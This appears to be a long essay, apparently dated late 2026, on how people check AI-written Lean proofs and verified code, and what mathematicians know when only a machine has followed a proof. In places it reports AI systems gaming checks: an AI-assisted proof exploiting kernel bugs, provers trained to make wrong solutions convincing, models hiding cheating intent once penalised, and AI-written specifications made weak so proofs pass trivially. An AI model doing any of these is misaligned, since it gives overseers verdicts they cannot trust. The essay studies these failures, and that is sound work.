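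Both of those statements are short enough to check in a few minutes. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups takes far longer to check. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the theorem lists every one of them, including 26 exceptional cases called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom recently announced a formal proof. The file containing the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. About 5,600 of these lines contain the definitions the statement depends on, since Mathlib still lacks most of the sporadic groups. At a minute a line, reading them would take about 93 hours. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully. He thought by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

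That is better evidence than it may sound, but it catches only some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real sporadic group would be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and nobody could prove it. But if a definition were so loose that one entry on the list covered groups it shouldn't, the theorem would be weaker than the real one and still provable, and only someone who read the definitions would notice.

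Sometimes the Lean code doesn't attempt the main theorem. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers with new mathematical results. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models had worked on each result for three hours on average. Buzzard counts 290 results that came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" next to the paper could easily assume that it did.

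The other Lean files may well be fine, and Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail, but by mid-November nobody had systematically asked the four questions about them. OpenAI has meanwhile retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes the same tests on a smaller collection, 26 Lean files behind the pages of an AI-written website. Six kernels accepted every file, yet 13 statements on the website claimed more than the files prove.

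### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

When Lean compiles code, the tactics build their proofs and the kernel checks them. Until somebody does this, the proof is unchecked. Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's last theorem on his own computer, where he had isolated the code because AI-written code can in theory delete files while it runs. The computer quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't vouch for the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

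The version of Lean also matters. Two of the 26 files on Artificial Wasteland no longer compiled under the newest release, although nobody had edited them.

Code can compile without proving the theorem. *The Math Is Haunted*, a post on the blog overreacted, explains that authors may write "sorry" in place of a proof so that they can work on the rest first. They may also add axioms, and anyone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line. In a large project, a file that nobody has read may redefine a term in the theorem's statement.

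A tool called Comparator guards against all of this. The verifier prepares a "challenge" file, which contains the statement with "sorry" as its proof and imports only trusted code such as Mathlib. Comparator checks that the submitted code proves exactly this statement, using only axioms on an approved list. The list normally has Lean's three standard axioms:

- Two propositions that imply each other are equal.
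- If we group objects by some relation, related objects end up in the same group.
- We can pick an element from any type that isn't empty.

Comparator works less well when the challenge asks for an answer as well as a proof. For example, someone asked whether a conjecture is true could give the conjecture itself as the answer and then prove that the two are equivalent. According to the documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index, another verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers.

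### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. If a bug lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, it will accept a proof of any statement.

This happened in public on 25 July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture in Lean, which he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's official kernel accepted the disproof, as did a week-old version of nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug, and Lean's developers produced a fix within an hour.

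Nanoda was supposed to catch this kind of problem. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, De Moura (2026) explains that the two kernels had unrelated faults. The official kernel didn't check one part of a complicated kind of definition. Nanoda did check that part, but it lacked a different check, so an old version wrongly accepted the expression the disproof contained there. By then, nanoda's fault had been public for a week, and the current version no longer had it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

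Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, sees little value in a second checker. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), on his blog Machine Logic, he compares it to a spare car that the driver tows everywhere and that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a proof assistant's own kernel had accepted. He thinks the real problem is that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle has only a few basic principles in its kernel and derives complicated kinds of definition from them outside it, where mistakes can't lead to a contradiction.

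Paulson's complaint about second checkers soon looked too strong. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, working with a security-focused AI system, found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught every one. Paulson's complaint about the kernel's size is harder to answer, and Lean's developers are now simplifying the logic a kernel must implement. A second kernel protects better against accidents than against a determined prover. Two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance, but a prover with information about a different mistake in each kernel can try to build a proof that exploits both.

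There is little evidence that AI provers exploit bugs in proof checkers on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless explicitly asked to. He works on Lean and would probably have heard of a clear case. But the extra checks mostly take computer time, so it seems sensible to run them anyway.

A better remedy is to prove that a kernel never accepts a false proof. Lean has come with two kernels of this kind since October. Anthropic's Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and the proof about it, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. De Moura (2026) states in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that whenever con-leche accepts some code, all the definitions and theorems in that code can be interpreted as facts about sets. A contradiction can't be interpreted this way, so con-leche can't accept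 a proof of one. This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel and answers the worry that Lean's logic might itself be inconsistent.

The guarantee assumes that set theory is consistent. It also assumes that the proof about con-leche does not depend on a bug in the official Lean kernel, which checked that proof. Even a correct program can go wrong if there is a bug in the compiler, the software that translates it into instructions for the computer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler bug would now have to affect both versions to let a false proof through.

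Checking is still fast. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. De Moura is more worried about size than speed, because one existing Lean project has more than 50 million lines and some people propose libraries of over a billion. The current method of passing proofs to separate kernels doesn't work at that scale.

### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

People used all of these tools within a day on a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof, which he had found with Claude. There was no paper, only a four-page note and the Lean code (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof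 of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The code had about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct and meets all four of Buzzard's criteria.

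The statement was the easy part because Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted long before anyone had a proof. The hypothesis is that every complex number s at which the zeta function is 0 has real part 1/2, unless s is 1 or a negative even integer. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires it to have one everywhere, so the definition excludes that case. A reader has very little new to check compared with the 5,600 lines for the finite simple groups.

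Many people did the rest independently. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records run times for Sutherland's checks at MIT. Nanoda took about 28 minutes with 80 parallel processes, and con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds with 64. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version of con-leche supports it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that Rubinstein recompiled everything at the University of Waterloo and got the same results from the official kernel and nanoda.

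| Buzzard's question | How people answered it for the Riemann hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement match? | Experts had already vetted Mathlib's definition | yes |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof | no errors |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Two independent tools compared the theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | exact match, with only the three standard axioms |
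| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | The official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several independent kernels checked the exported proof | all accepted it |

Claude was involved in almost every stage. It helped find the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This would be a serious weakness if the verdict depended on trusting Claude, but nanoda and the official kernel are older than con-leche and come from other developers. Sutherland also published the exported proof with instructions, so anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can rerun the checks without AI. The exported file contains only the finished proof and no code that could interfere with a checker.

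Alpöge and Claude worked for months on a proof that con-leche checked in minutes. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 the length of the original. Six kernels accepted the shorter proof too. Mathematicians still have to find out why the proof works, but they can know that the theorem is true before they do.

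### Whether the written proof is also right

Most AI-written formal proofs accompany a paper, so readers may assume that Lean has checked the paper's argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* that it hasn't, because the formal proof may follow a different argument.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They asked ChatGPT to turn a wrong proof of this claim into Lean code. The proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof that uses the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem is true and Lean accepted the code, but the user's argument was still wrong.

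We should expect this from how AI systems produce such code. The system starts from a formal statement and a written proof, then writes Lean code and revises it until the kernel accepts it. Nothing in this loop tests whether the formal argument follows the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in a much more important case. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. The announcement came with a paper and Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using the first m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code uses m + 5, so it is weaker because it requires control over one more derivative. Elsewhere, the Lean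 code proves a different bound on the effect of pressure by a different method.

They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong. The formal proof works with the weaker lemma, so anyone who only wants to know whether solutions can become infinite can rely on the Lean code. But no machine has checked the paper's m + 4 estimate, so anyone who wants to use that estimate in new work or borrow the paper's method has to check that part of the paper in the ordinary way.

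Translating the Lean proof back into English would give a written argument closer to the formal one, but a person would have to check the new translation, and it still wouldn't show that the original paper was right. *LeanSide* (2026) surveys ways to measure how faithful a translation is. Researchers compare the meaning of matching steps, test whether two formal versions of a statement imply each other, or compare which steps depend on which. Some insert a false step to see whether the system silently repairs it. These tests would help with the cubic example, but passing them wouldn't prove that the translation is faithful.

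Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Suppose a textbook defines n as the least number for which a certain equation has no solution, and then does some trivial algebra with n. If there is no such number, the passage has no proper meaning. Lean code can hide the problem, because Lean's function for the least member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. To translate all such passages faithfully, a program would have to determine which equations have solutions, which no program can do in general.

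This result is correct but has limited practical relevance. It concerns a program that must handle every possible text, but a mathematician who meets a doubtful definition can ask the author to prove that the number exists. The result also doesn't show that AI systems will often mistranslate the texts people actually write. Experience provides better evidence of that. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 machine-checked declarations. Lean users soon found serious mistakes. Meta reported that it had formalized 56% of one book's target statements, but a reader who went through them couldn't find a single accurate one. Other AI systems had done most of the checking for faithfulness.

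Mistranslated definitions do more damage in a shared library than in a single paper. If a definition is wrong, the theorems that rely on it are still proved, but they are about something other than what their names suggest, and later proofs will cite them. For this reason, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* but oppose doing it as fast as possible, which they fear could do "lasting damage".

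## What people know when only a machine has followed the proof

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. If some maps needed a fifth colour, there would be a smallest one, and they showed that it would have to contain at least one of well over a thousand arrangements of regions. They then used a computer to show that it can't contain any of them, because each would let us replace the map with a smaller one that still needs five colours. The largest arrangements sit inside a ring of 14 regions, and a ring of that size has 199,291 essentially different colourings. The check took more than a thousand hours of computer time, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

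### Whether a proof has to be surveyable

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting Appel and Haken's proof changed what mathematicians mean by "proof". Until then proofs had been surveyable, meaning that a competent person could go through them from beginning to end. Readers of Appel and Haken have to accept two claims instead. The first is that if a certain computer running a certain program outputs "yes" for every arrangement, then none of the arrangements can occur in the smallest map that needs five colours. The second is that a computer did output those results. The second claim reports the result of an experiment, so Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-colour theorem partly from experience, much as they know the results of physics.

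Tymoczko compared this to a story about Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. At first Simon publishes ordinary proofs. Later he justifies some results only by saying he has checked them, and the Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought "the computer says" has the same form. People have better reasons to trust computers than the Martians have to trust Simon, but those reasons also come from experience.

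Paul Teller replied a year later that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what makes something a proof. He argued that computers extend people's ability to check proofs, as pen and paper did. This is plausible as a point about the word "proof", but it doesn't answer Tymoczko's point about knowledge, since anyone who relies on the computer's result still has to trust that the computer worked properly.

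People who read proofs also depend on experience, which is a problem for Tymoczko. They trust their eyes, their memory of page 10 when they get to page 200, and often their colleagues. Riehl, in *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?*, recalls that 12 referees spent four years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture and reported that they were 99% certain of it, though they couldn't check all the computer calculations. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, by the forensic psychiatrist Fukui (2026), describes how Vladimir Voevodsky found a false lemma in one of his own important papers years after publication. Nobody had noticed because people rarely check the technical details in papers by an author they trust. If depending on a fallible process makes knowledge empirical, then most knowledge of long proofs was already empirical before Appel and Haken used a computer.

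Tyler Burge drew the opposite conclusion in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). He held that people are entitled to believe what they understand someone to be telling them, unless they have a reason for doubt. They don't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable, because an intelligible statement is normally a sign of a rational source. On Burge's account, hearing a mathematician state a theorem gives us access to the theorem but isn't part of our justification for believing it. Memory plays a similar role when we read a long proof. He extended this view to computers, concluding that someone could learn a theorem from a machine and still know it independently of experience.

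Intelligibility is a much weaker sign of a rational source than it was in 1998, because language models now write fluent, intelligible proofs of false statements. Burge's principle allows for this, since reasons for doubt can override it. But people then need another reason to trust the machine, and for a proof assistant that reason is largely its design and track record, as Tymoczko would have expected.

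Kenny Easwaran asked what a reader has to take on trust, which is a more useful question for a verifier. *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability* (2009) discusses a test for prime numbers that Michael Rabin developed from earlier work by Gary Miller. The tester picks a random number, called a base, and does a short calculation with it. If the number under test isn't prime, at least three quarters of the possible bases will reveal this. A number that isn't prime therefore has less than one chance in a trillion of passing the test with twenty randomly chosen bases. Few published proofs are that reliable, yet mathematicians don't count twenty passes as a proof.

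Easwaran's explanation is that a proof should be transferable, so that an expert can become convinced just by considering the proof. Someone who reads a list of twenty bases can't become convinced this way, because the tester might have tried thousands and listed only the twenty that happened to pass. Records of the sum-check protocol have the same defect.

A Lean proof does better than either, because readers can run a kernel on the file themselves instead of trusting its author. But they are then convinced by the kernel's answer, and most never consider the steps. Readers still have to trust the kernel, and people disagreed in 2026 about how much that matters.

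### The dispute of 2026

After OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and grasp. They value proofs because they give people reasons to believe a theorem that don't depend on anyone's testimony. They accept that mathematicians constantly borrow results from fields they don't know and that published proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, but they care that a mathematician could in principle go back and check.

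The Riemann proof is an awkward case by that standard. At ten seconds a line and eight hours a day, one person would need over 16 years to read the original code, but less than a month to read a later, much shorter version. These estimates make the proof look easier to survey than it is, because one line can be a command that makes Lean fill in hundreds of steps. A determined person could perhaps survey the shorter version, but would probably reach the end without knowing why the theorem is true. Being able to check a proof is different from being able to understand it, and De Toffoli and Duede's conclusion depends on the ability to understand it.

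Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician writing for Proofs and Prompts, believes claims that people have verified in Lean, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes in accepting nothing until he has tried to doubt it. For example, anyone who tries to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points soon becomes convinced that it can't. Trying to refute the claim is what convinces them, and Friedman thinks a certificate can't replace that. He says he doesn't know that OpenAI's results are true until he has studied them.

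Following Friedman's standard is a good habit for a mathematician, but it is a very demanding definition of knowledge. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* points out that no researcher can personally verify every result that new work depends on. Friedman's standard would therefore mean that most mathematicians don't know most of the theorems they use.

The angriest contribution came from two computer scientists, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton. In 1979 they and Alan Perlis had argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading the proof, criticising it, simplifying it and using it elsewhere. They concluded that formal verification of programs would fail because nobody would want to read the proofs. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply the same argument to AI. They regard OpenAI's release as pollution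 because proofs now take almost no effort to produce, while human attention is as scarce as ever. They say a machine-checked proof conveys only one bit of information, whether it was verified.

Several of their supporting claims are wrong. They say that accepting a Lean proof means trusting the language model that wrote it, but the kernel checks the proof wherever it came from. They predict that formal provers will always fail on truly interesting theorems. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawn papers as evidence against machine checking, but the three retracted over a sign error had no Lean code.

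In their better argument, they assume that the statement is right and the kernel is flawless, and then ask "So what?" They think a proof is effectively useless if a graduate student can't take a new idea from it. As a test, they suggest that developers pick one theorem and send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the proof and answer questions from the floor.

The strongest reply is that none of this affects whether the theorem is true. A sound kernel accepts a proof only if the statement follows from the axioms, whether or not anyone reads the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that Lean certifies correctness well beyond what journals normally demand. Fukui adds that this authority is unusual because anyone can repeat its work. Simon's admirers could rely only on Simon, but someone who doubts a machine-checked proof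 can run six kernels by different programmers on the same file and inspect the code of each.

I think this settles the question of truth. The Riemann hypothesis is true whether or not we reserve the word "proof" for arguments people can grasp, as De Toffoli and Duede may want to. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson go further and argue that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have value as a source of knowledge. That may well be right about what else people want from a proof, but it seems wrong for an engineer who only wants to know whether a calculation can fail.

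### Truth, reasons and methods

Someone checking a proof can learn that its conclusion is true, why it is true, and whether the method works elsewhere. *The Purpose of Proofs* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, mentions the first two together, and a good written proof usually provides both. AI provers have made it common to learn only that the conclusion is true.

The first can be very useful. Miller's original test for primes makes no random choices. To test a number n, it tries every base up to a limit, which can be as low as 2(ln n)² if the generalized Riemann hypothesis is true. For a 100-digit number that is about 106,000 bases, which a computer can try quickly. Until November 2026, a pass proved that the number was prime only if the hypothesis was true. Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in the form this test needs, so a pass is now an unconditional proof. A programmer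 who uses the test benefits without having to understand the zeta function. DeMillo and Lipton reply that nobody systematically goes through mathematics removing such conditions, and that interesting conditional results stay interesting anyway. But the condition matters to anyone who has to rely on the test's answer.

Kevin Buzzard gave Fortune (2026) a small example of the second kind of gain. If someone tells him that 131 × 137 is four million, he can reject it without a calculator because two odd numbers can't have an even product. In his view, people understand a result once they grasp the idea behind it well enough to work the result out again. A calculator would also have caught the mistake, but his reason applies to every pair of odd numbers.

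Knowing why a result is true also shows where it stops being true. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. Euler published a proof in the 1750s, but nobody had yet defined the solids precisely enough to exclude those for which the formula fails.

| Solid | V | E | F | V − E + F |
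|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 8 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Square picture frame with mitred corners | 16 | 32 | 16 | 0 |
| Cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside | 16 | 24 | 12 | 4 |

A later proof by Augustin-Louis Cauchy shows what goes wrong. He imagined removing one face and stretching the rest of the surface flat, like rubber, then simplifying the flat network piece by piece. A cube's surface can be flattened this way, but a picture frame's can't because of the hole through the middle, and the hollow cube has a second, inner surface that stays closed. Anyone who follows Cauchy's argument can see that it works only for a solid without holes or hollows, even if the theorem's statement doesn't include that condition.

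Mathematicians seem to miss the third gain, knowledge of methods, most in AI proofs. Alpöge credits Claude with an important step in the Riemann proof, a chain of constructions whose length grows with √X. Fukui says that nobody can carry the idea to the next problem until somebody understands why it works, and he calls this gap an "understanding debt". People also learn methods from work outside the finished proof. Tao (2025) points to the strategies they try, the comparisons they make with earlier work and the lessons they draw from failed attempts. Much of this only makes the researchers more skilled, but some of it affects how they order an argument or choose notation. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says that his real innovation was a pair of definitions, though solving a famous problem with one of them did more for his reputation.

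Formalisation can by itself provide some understanding beyond a yes-or-no verdict, especially when it fails. Fukui submitted a sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A referee thought it very unlikely to be right and suggested that he put it into Lean. One step used the fact that a certain polynomial isn't a square, but it required the stronger fact that the polynomial's values are never square numbers. For example, t² + 1 isn't the square of any polynomial, but its value at t = 0 is 1, which is a square number. Lean verified that the theorem follows if the missing claim is true, but when Fukui wrote that claim down as a separate hypothesis, he saw that he had never proved it.

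### What an overseer needs

Before acting on a conclusion, an overseer needs to know that it is true and that it answers the question people meant to ask, but can learn later why it is true. For example, someone deciding whether to use a prime number in an encryption system would not make the system safer by understanding the zeta function, and studying it could make them miss a deadline.

Knowing that a theorem is true doesn't help anyone notice that it answers the wrong question, since the wrong theorem can also be true. In the deliberately faulty version of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for 20. Anyone who had asked why the theorem held for 20 would have seen those two primes and realised that something was wrong. An overseer could also have caught the error without reading the proof, by reading the formal statement carefully or asking for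 the two primes that add up to 20. Either check takes less work than following a long argument. But an overseer has to think of a revealing example before asking about it, and people who understand why a result holds are better at finding its awkward cases, as Cauchy's proof suggests.

An overseer needs to understand the proof's method when circumstances change, as when Königsberg gets an eighth bridge. Similarly, anyone who approves one plan may have to decide a week later whether the same reasoning covers a slightly different one. Asking the AI system for a new proof each time would be adequate if every later question had an exact formal statement.

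### Making AI proofs readable

People have started to work backwards from the Lean code. A 265-page guide to the Riemann proof appeared within days, but it reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove. Three mathematicians also proposed a Polymath project, an open online collaboration, partly to produce a readable proof.

A paper in ordinary mathematical prose isn't necessarily easier to read. One of OpenAI's October papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her as saying of OpenAI's paper that it is "impossible to read it without AI help". She asked OpenAI's model Astra to state two of the main properties of a construction, and it assembled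 them from claims scattered over the whole paper. That is a sensible way to read a badly written paper, but it means that her understanding of the argument partly depends on a summary that no kernel has checked.

A more ambitious idea is to train models to write arguments that are easy to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics problems. They had found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow, and people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them. So they trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and trained a larger model to write solutions the verifier would accept. The larger model was rewarded for correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and for wrong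 ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. They repeated this for several rounds, and the verifier learned from the latest wrong solutions.

The verifier became harder to fool. People got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although nobody had trained the model on human judgements, but they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The helpful prover also gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correct answers alone. And the method needs problems with known answers, which people lack when they most need help with checking.

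I think the result about sneaky solutions deserves more attention than it usually gets. A style that makes correct arguments easy to follow can apparently coexist with one that makes wrong arguments convincing, and a reader won't know which prover wrote the page. Convincing prose doesn't affect a kernel's check, so readable prose is safest alongside a formal proof.

Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day, in *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), compared several such games in theory and tested them on a small graph problem and on checking code. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that when they penalised a model for writing down its intention to cheat on programming tasks, it learned to keep cheating without writing the intention down. This danger matters less for proofs, which can be valid however the model found them, than for explanations of the model's behaviour, which are useless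 if they don't give its actual reasons.

So far the most convincing way to make an AI's ideas readable has been for experts to rewrite them. On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song settled a problem that had been open for decades in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. In a network where every link has a weight, a minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", and that they carefully verified the argument before simplifying and clarifying it.

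Nobody needed the proof to trust a particular tree. No cheaper tree exists if every unused link costs at least as much as the most expensive link on the tree's path between the same two points, and computer scientists already knew how to check this in linear time. The proof was needed for the claim about all networks, which no number of test runs could establish. Even that claim changes little in practice, because the best earlier algorithm was slower by a factor of less than five on any network that fits in a computer. Most of the proof's value is in its reasons and method, which the rewritten version makes available to other people. Rewriting this one paper took three specialists, so most of the 722 that OpenAI released in a single day will probably have to wait.

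## Proofs that an AI system's output meets a specification

People mostly ask AI systems for things other than theorems, such as a program, a delivery plan or a controller for a heating system. An AI system can supply any of these with a proof that it meets a specification, which is a formal statement of what it must do. A small checker can then accept or reject the proof. The person who asked doesn't have to trust the AI system or understand its work, but does have to be happy with the specification.

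### Code that carries its own proof

This idea is much older than AI systems that can program. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, showed how the core of an operating system could safely run a stranger's program. A year later came a fuller account from Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). It works like this:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, with rules such as which parts of memory a program may read.
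2. The author sends the finished program and a formal proof.
3. The recipient's computer goes through the program and works out a logical formula whose truth guarantees that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker tests whether the proof proves that formula. If it does, the program can run without further safety checks.

The third step ties the proof to the program, because the recipient derives the formula from the code that arrived. The author therefore can't get an unsafe program accepted by attaching a valid proof about a different one. If someone tampers with the code on the way, the check will usually fail, and if it still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. The recipient has to trust only the policy and the checking software, which can have faults, as Lean's kernel did.

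Necula's main example is a short routine that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only memory it is allowed to read, and that its result is an integer. It doesn't show that the integer is the sum, so a routine that always returned 0 would also pass. This was enough for Necula, who wanted to protect the host from the code, but proving that the result is the sum would require a stronger specification.

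### A sorting program that sorts nothing

Suppose people ask for a program that sorts lists of numbers, and specify only that the output list is in order. An AI system could reply with this Lean code:

```
def sortList (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem inOrder (xs : List Nat) : (sortList xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

The first line is the program, which takes any list and returns the empty list, `[]`. The theorem states that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The proof uses the fact that this holds for an empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, because the theorem is true.

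The missing condition has to connect the output to the input, but several obvious ways of stating it are still too weak. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the right output is 1, 3, 3.

| Specification | A wrong output that meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | the empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It also contains every number from the input at least once | 1, 1, 3 |
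| The output is in order, and each number appears exactly as often as in the input | none |

The last specification allows only one output for each input, because the output has to start with the smallest number, continue with the smallest of the rest, and so on. The program that always returns an empty list now fails on every input except the empty list.

A program that does meet the specification takes the numbers one at a time and inserts each into the output in front of the first number that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none. We can prove this for every possible list. At the start, no numbers have been taken and the output is empty, so the output is in order and contains exactly the numbers taken so far. Each insertion keeps both of these true, so they are still true when every number has been taken.

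The specification still doesn't cover speed. A program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order would also meet the specification, but sorting 20 different numbers this way could take 77 years at a billion arrangements a second.

### What AI systems have proved about their code

Dafny is a programming language whose built-in verifier checks code against conditions that the programmer writes beside it, such as postconditions, which the result must meet. In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report that their AI system got 725 of the 782 programs in a standard test set through the verifier. They also found that passing the verifier and passing ordinary tests measure different things.

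Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier method of writing verified code, using Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 small programming problems with ten attempts at each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked only matters such as whether they always finish. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Most of the programs were fine, and 92.6% of all attempts passed the basic tests, but the proofs established almost nothing about what the programs compute. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting "verified" as a single number, not the earlier method, which never asked for postconditions.

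Their own system makes the AI write a specification and prove that every component meets it, but 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one set of problems, and 229 of 1,545 failed on another. Possible causes include weak specifications and mistakes in the tests or in translating the code. In one of their examples, the specification for "return the largest number" requires only that the result is at least 0, so a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 would satisfy it. On the second set of problems, they also checked the specifications, partly by running them on right and wrong answers. Only 535 of the 1,316 programs that had passed both the verifier and the tests also passed these checks. An AI system that writes its own specification can make the proof easy by writing a weak one, even if it doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

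*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that asks AI agents to write and verify 43 collections of code. People reviewed all 2,705 of its specifications. The best agent tested, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 collections within 90 minutes. Newer models would probably do better.

In five cases an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler and slower one that was easier to verify. These agents proved all 250 of the relevant specifications, compared with 201 when they had to keep the original algorithms. The new programs were correct, but the specifications didn't include a speed requirement.

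Most benchmarks of this kind also use programs written in the language of the proof tool, but the software that people rely on is usually written in other languages. *AutoSpec* (2026) tests agents on existing Rust code that a tool has translated into Lean. A proof about the translation is useful only if the translation behaves like the original.

### Models that prove each answer

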